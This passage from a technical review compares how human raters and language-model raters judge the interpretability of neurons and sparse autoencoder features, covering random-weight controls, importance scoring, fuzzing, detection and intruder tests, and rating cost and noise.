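One group of participants worked with 80 neurons from throughout the network, and the other worked with directions that combine several neurons. To find these directions, the researchers took the 300 images that most activated each neuron and applied non-negative matrix factorisation to the network's responses, one neuron's images at a time. This method approximates a table of activations as sums of a few non-negative patterns. It has a similar purpose to a sparse autoencoder but is a different technique.

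Participants did significantly better with the directions in all three experiments, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. If all the strongly activating images show fish and all the others show dogs, a participant can pick the fish without knowing what the unit detects. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore chose weakly activating images from similar categories where they could. The advantage remained, though they think they only partly fixed the problem.

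The task also measures something different from Jermyn's. *Local vs distributed representations* describes the result as a "loose proxy" for interpretability, since people can group images correctly without being able to explain why they belong together. The neurons did worse even though the images for each one came from its top 150 activations, which left out the weaker range where polysemantic neurons often look worst.

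Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a larger problem with the task in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about what it detects. Participants should have been right half the time, but they were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials with ResNet-50 and 53.6% of 1,840 trials with another network, ViT-B/32. They could still rule out the answer that resembled the weakly activating images.

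The shortcut therefore added about ten percentage points in ResNet-50, the same architecture as in the 2024 experiments. Participants in both groups could use it, so it doesn't overturn the advantage of directions over neurons. But it might have helped one group more than the other, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Colin and colleagues replaced the task with two others. In the first, participants studied a feature's images and then clicked where they expected it to fire on a new image. In the second, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people, covering features that sparse autoencoders had found in six image models.

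On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the median score ranged from 71 for the model DINOv2 to 86 for a model trained on labelled images. All six autoencoders were trained in the same basic way, so how interpretable the features are depends a good deal on the model they come from. That is another reason not to treat 12 out of 14 as a general score for sparse autoencoders.

In the second task, Colin and colleagues also measured agreement between participants, a check that was missing in 2023. They used a language model to convert different people's descriptions of the same feature into vectors, then measured how similar the vectors were. The scores ranged from 0.433 to 0.519 across the six models, where 1 would mean identical vectors. DINOv2 had the lowest agreement, but its participants were the most confident, at 3.68 out of 5. Overall, confidence was only weakly correlated with agreement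 (0.30) and with how well the descriptions matched the images (0.34).

Jermyn's rubric gives up to 3 of its 14 points for the rater's confidence. If confidence predicts as little for a single rater, those points may reward features that merely feel clear. The evidence on confidence comes from images and from people without training in the field, so it may not apply fully to an expert reading text. Even if Jermyn's confidence was uninformative, the median feature interval would still score at least 9 of the remaining 11 points without those 3.

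Colin and colleagues' pilot study offers some support for how Bricken and colleagues distributed their ratings. It found that testing more features gave steadier estimates for a whole model than testing the same features more often. This suggests that Jermyn would have learned more about the typical feature by rating one interval from each of 412 units, but less about how interpretability changes with activation.

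### Neurons as units of explanation

Colin and colleagues studied only features, on the grounds that neurons are often polysemantic, so their experiment couldn't show whether neurons are worth reconsidering. Recent evidence on that question comes from circuit tracing, in which researchers try to identify the parts of a model responsible for a particular behaviour. A good unit for this purpose lets a researcher explain the behaviour with few parts.

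Marks and colleagues had found a large advantage for features here as well. On subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half of it. The error terms represent what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and each can contain a lot of information. Marks and colleagues warn that this makes the comparison with neurons unfair. When they removed the error terms for the running total between layers, the circuits performed much worse.

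In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues challenged the advantage of features over neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that circuits built from MLP neurons could be as small as circuits built from features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on the same kind of agreement task. This makes neurons plausible units again for tracing a computation, especially since they require no autoencoder and leave no reconstruction error. It doesn't contradict Jermyn's ratings, because a neuron can be one of a small number that drive a behaviour and still respond to several unrelated kinds of text.

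## Human ratings compared with automated scores

Jermyn rated only 162 units because the work was slow. To test many more, Bricken and colleagues used Claude 2, Anthropic's language model, for a similar task. They ran one automated test on what activates a unit and another on its logit weights. Features scored higher than neurons on both.

### Claude's explanations and predictions

The first test follows a method that Steven Bills and colleagues developed for neurons. Claude reads 49 short text examples, with the unit's activation at each token rounded to a whole number from 0 to 9. Ten examples come from the top of the unit's activation range, 24 from lower in the range, and five from random text. The other ten show the tokens that most activate the unit in different contexts. Claude also sees the tokens with the highest and lowest logit weights, then writes a short explanation of what the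 unit responds to.

In a fresh conversation, Claude receives this explanation and 60 new examples of nine tokens each, and predicts the unit's activation on every token, for a total of 540 predictions per unit. The score is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and true activations, which measures how similarly the two lists rank the tokens. A score of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. If Claude predicts the same value for every token, usually 0, the unit scores 0.

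Half of the 60 examples come from across the unit's range of activation, as in Jermyn's ratings. Ten more are random, and 20 show the unit's top tokens in other contexts to catch explanations that are too broad. If a feature responds to "the" only in text about machine learning, the explanation "the word 'the'" will produce many false predictions.

In the second test, Claude gets the same explanation and a list of 100 tokens. Half are random, and half rank roughly 10th to 60th among the unit's positive logit weights. Claude judges whether each token could plausibly come next when the unit is active. Its average accuracy was 74% for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

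Both tests use material that Claude hadn't seen when it wrote the explanation, which the human rubric did not do. The second test is only partly independent, because Claude had already seen the top ten tokens, which probably gave it a good idea of the next 50. Claude also sometimes failed to mark off its explanation, so its full reasoning went into the prediction stage and could reveal specific words. This happened more often for neurons (19%) than for features (13%), so it can't easily explain why features did better.

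The automated tests partly make up for the lack of a second human rater, because Claude also ranked features above neurons and is unlikely to have the same weaknesses as a judge as Jermyn.

### Reweighting the examples

A test that takes half its examples from a feature's active range isn't representative of ordinary text, where the feature almost never fires. Bricken and colleagues tried to correct for this with what they call importance scoring. Each token in a random example gets a weight of 1, and each token in an example from an activation interval gets:

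weight = (share of all tokens on which the feature fires) × (share of those activations in that interval)

Many features' scores then fell to almost zero because the random examples carried nearly all the weight. A typical feature fires on one token in 10,000. The ten random examples contain 90 tokens, with a total weight of 90. The other 50 examples contain 450 tokens, each with a weight of at most 0.0001, for a total of at most 0.045. If Claude wrongly predicts that the feature fires on one random token, that error therefore counts more than 20 times as much as all its correct predictions on the other 450 tokens.

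Importance scoring also favours overly narrow explanations, since Claude can do well by nearly always predicting zero. Neurons' scores fell less, probably because neurons are active on much more ordinary text. On average, 46% of their activations on the random examples were above zero, compared with 12% for features. (Even 12% is surprisingly high for features this rare.)

The weights are right in principle, but ten random examples are far too few. A researcher would need about 1,100 random nine-token examples to expect one activation of a feature that fires on one token in 10,000. The low scores are therefore weak evidence against the explanations.

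### The randomized transformer

The human and automated results disagreed on a control experiment. To test whether their features reflected what the model had learned or just patterns in the text, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each of the trained model's weight matrices and trained a sparse autoencoder on the shuffled model.

Human raters scored A/1's features higher than the randomized transformer's, but the randomized transformer's features had the higher median score on Claude's activation test.

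Many of the randomized transformer's features respond to a single token, such as "span" or "nature". These features score well because Claude can describe each one in a few words and predict its activations almost perfectly. A/1 has some single-token features too, but the randomized transformer has more, and they respond to the same token even when only weakly active. The randomized transformer's other features scored about as badly as neurons, and well below the corresponding features in A/1.

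Features like these don't require any learning. Even with shuffled weights, each token presumably still produces its own distinctive pattern of activations, which the autoencoder can pick out. But shuffling the weights destroys any sensible link between the feature and the model's output.

The human ratings of the randomized transformer also fell into two groups, one at 0 and one above it. The upper group scored lower than A/1 because the rubric gives points for logit effects, and these features received none. A perfect single-token feature could therefore score at most 11.

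A perfect single-token feature from a model that had learned nothing would score 11, well above the paper's threshold of 8 and one point below A/1's median of 12. Without its 1 to 3 points for logit effects, the median A/1 interval would have scored 9 to 11 out of 11, no better than that feature.

The evidence about outputs, rather than the human rater, therefore seems to explain the difference. Claude's own logit test supports this, with a median of 74% for A/1 and 50% for the randomized transformer. Comparing only Jermyn's scores for confidence, activations and specificity would settle the question.

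### Larger random models and random autoencoders

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found the same weakness in Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used a test called fuzzing, in which a language model reads an explanation and judges whether the highlighted tokens in a passage activate the feature.

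In the largest model, scores for the trained version overlapped with scores for versions whose weights had been replaced with random noise and versions from before any training. The trained and random versions differed more in the smallest models.

Heap and colleagues ran a further control that helps explain this. They took a trained model and gave each token a new random input vector every time it appeared. Scores fell almost to chance. A high score evidently requires a token to have the same input vector each time it appears, but not a trained model.

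Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models that the automated scores did not reflect. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as expected of more abstract features, whereas in random models they still responded to only one or a few. They therefore recommend routinely comparing results with those from a random model. They say the 2023 scores separated trained from random one-layer models, but only the logit test did.

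In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model but randomly fixed part of the autoencoder, either the features' directions or their activation patterns. These autoencoders had an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A high score therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the model's own features, even when the model is trained.

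*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested whether several measures could distinguish trained autoencoders from an untrained one or from random activations in image models. One existing score hardly changed, but scores based on how well features match concepts that people had labelled in the images were clearly lower without the trained autoencoders. Human judgement can therefore still be useful in an automated test if people label the data beforehand.

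### Cost, noise and subjectivity

The most obvious objection to human rating is the amount of work it takes. Rating all 11 intervals of every feature that remained in A/1 would require almost 40,000 scores, about 100 times as many as Jermyn gave, and later autoencoders have millions of features. Human raters also make mistakes and can apply different standards, as they did in the 2022 study.

Better sampling can reduce the cost of human ratings. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure how well an explanation of an image model's neuron matches the neuron's activations across a whole image collection. It estimates that having three people label every image would cost about $600 per explanation. A small random sample would be cheaper but might contain no examples of a rare concept.

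They therefore mostly show raters images that strongly activate the neuron and that a low-compute image model predicts will contain the concept. They then weight the answers to correct for this selection. Importance scoring uses the same principle, but they choose images so that each contributes about equally to the result. In the 2023 test, ten random examples received nearly all the weight.

They also correct for mistakes. In a trial with clear concepts such as "lizard", paid online raters were wrong about 13% of the time. Suppose a concept appears in 1% of images, and two of three raters report it in a particular image. A majority vote would count it as present, but Bayes' rule gives:

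P(present) = (0.87² × 0.13 × 0.01) / (0.87² × 0.13 × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.87 × 0.99) ≈ 0.06

Even if all three raters reported it, the probability would be only about 75%. *Beyond Top Activations*, the 2026 version of this work, reports needing about one-thirteenth as many images and a third as many ratings per image, which together cut the cost about 40-fold.

This approach also covers sensitivity, which the 2023 rubric left out, because it looks for the concept in images that don't activate the neuron as well as in those that do. But the savings come from work on image models. Most people can recognise a lizard, while fewer can judge whether a passage is about abstract algebra, so the need for expert raters may still limit this approach for text.

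Cheaper ratings don't help if the experts' explanations are wrong. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1 investigate parts of language models that researchers had already explained, then compared the two sets of explanations. Some disagreements came from problems in the researchers' explanations. For example, researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but in a check on 150 passages, the head attended most to that token only 42% of the time.

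Haklay and colleagues also found signs that Claude had memorised published findings on at least one task, so agreement with the experts could be misleading too. They studied explanations of attention heads and other components, not ratings of features, but the same problem applies. If a language model's ratings differ from Jermyn's, the model isn't necessarily wrong.

### Claude as the rater

By May 2024, Anthropic was using Claude for most of the rating. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well a feature's description fitted the text that activated it. The scale ran from 0, for a description irrelevant to the whole passage, to 3, for one that cleanly identified the activating text.

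Automated scoring replaces only the rubric's step on activations. Templeton and colleagues tested features' effects on output separately, by forcing features to be highly active. When they set a Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" used automated ratings on the 0–3 scale for about 1,000 activations of each of four features, chosen because they were easy to interpret. It also compared random features with random neurons on this scale and on the 2023 prediction test, and the features scored higher on both. The researchers inspected 50 random features and 50 random neurons themselves and reached the same conclusion.

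As in 2023, weaker activations fitted the descriptions less well. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique by an outside researcher, argues that this makes the features' names misleading. By Anthropic's ratings, the passage at the median activation of the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is irrelevant to the bridge. The researcher estimates from a graph that the name fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations.

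Templeton and colleagues repeated the 2023 argument that strong activations affect the model most. That is a reasonable defence if the aim is to steer a model by turning a feature up, but a weaker one for monitoring. An alarm based on a "code error" feature would go off for many things that aren't code errors, and raising its threshold would make it miss some real ones.

In August 2024, Anthropic described two more tests, neither of which requires a written explanation. In the first, Claude writes two sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only one involves a given concept, such as photosynthesis. The researchers find a feature that is active on just one of them, show Claude other text that activates the feature, and ask which of the two sentences also activates it. In the second, Claude sees the examples that most strongly activate each of two features and decides which feature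 a new example belongs to.

Anthropic used these tests to compare six kinds of sparse autoencoder. The newer designs scored better than the standard one, but the tests were too coarse to distinguish the newer ones from each other. The researchers decided which tests to trust by checking whether scores improved as the autoencoder's training loss fell, since they strongly believed that lower loss meant better features.

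### Detection, fuzzing and intruders

Predicting an activation for every token is expensive. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) introduced fuzzing and a simpler test, detection, in which a language model reads an explanation and judges whether a passage activates the feature at all. They estimated that, with the open model Llama 3.1 70B, detection would cost $588 per 100,000 features and fuzzing $676. The cheapest version of the older prediction test would cost about $3,600.

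People also rated how well 81 explanations fitted passages of text, using a four-point scale and 700 passages in all. The correlation with these human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for the older test and 0.59 for detection. The two cheaper tests, fuzzing and detection, therefore agreed with people about as well as the older test, or better, though agreement was only moderate for all three.

Paulo and colleagues found another reason to include evidence about outputs. One feature was hard to describe from the text that activated it, but it made the model produce words about reputation. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly clearer effects on output, so a test based only on activations will undervalue some of these features.

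All these scores depend on the explanation as well as the feature, so a good feature can score badly if a language model describes it poorly. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) removed the explanation. The evaluator sees five passages, four that activate a feature to a similar degree and one intruder that doesn't, and has to find the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

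Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features and averaged 65% overall and 78% for the strongest activations. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores correlated at 0.85 with the human scores. On a set of 40 features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, while Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. Claude therefore agreed with one rater about as closely as the two people agreed with each other, though each of the 40 features had only three to five questions.

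A faster version used a small model to measure how similar the passages were. Its scores correlated with the human ones at only 0.48, perhaps because it gave too little weight to the highlighted tokens.

Even when automated scores agree closely with human ratings, both can be high for a model with random weights. If a feature fires only on "span", for example, "span" will be highlighted in four of the five passages, and both a person and Claude should spot the intruder at once, whether or not the model has learned anything.

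### How stable the automated scores are

Replacing people with language models doesn't remove the noise either. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text dataset, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the explanations and the explanations' wording. Together, these choices affected scores more than the type of autoencoder did. On the older prediction test, a feature's score with one random draw was almost unrelated to its score with another.

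Detection was the most stable test overall. Fuzzing, which agreed best with people in the earlier study, was unreliable even when the researchers only reworded the explanations. Scores averaged over many features were much steadier than scores for individual features. The 2023 comparison of features and neurons used averages and medians and found a large difference, so it is less vulnerable to this instability than a ranking of individual features would be.

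Some recent work has brought back the blinding and multiple raters of the earlier human studies, but with language models as the raters. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) tested autoencoders that need less storage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o rated 25 features from each design for coherence on a scale from 1 to 5, with the design hidden. The most compressed design averaged 2.83, compared with 3.59 for a standard autoencoder. The two models' ratings had a correlation of 0.74, but both models could make the same mistakes, and the study doesn't compare their ratings with human ones.

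The most common automated score is simpler. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the version used in SAEBench: a language model writes an explanation and predicts which of M new passages activate the feature. The score is the share it gets right:

score = (1/M) Σ 1[prediction is correct]

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) applied this kind of test to 100 neurons in a model designed to keep few neurons active at once. The test used ten passages that activated each neuron and ten that didn't, and the average score was 0.866. The researchers justify the test by saying that it agrees closely with human judgement, citing Paulo and colleagues. But the most similar test in that study, detection, had a correlation of only 0.59 with human ratings. The *Sparse Transformer* researchers also inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found that each responded to a specific concept,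 such as loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story.
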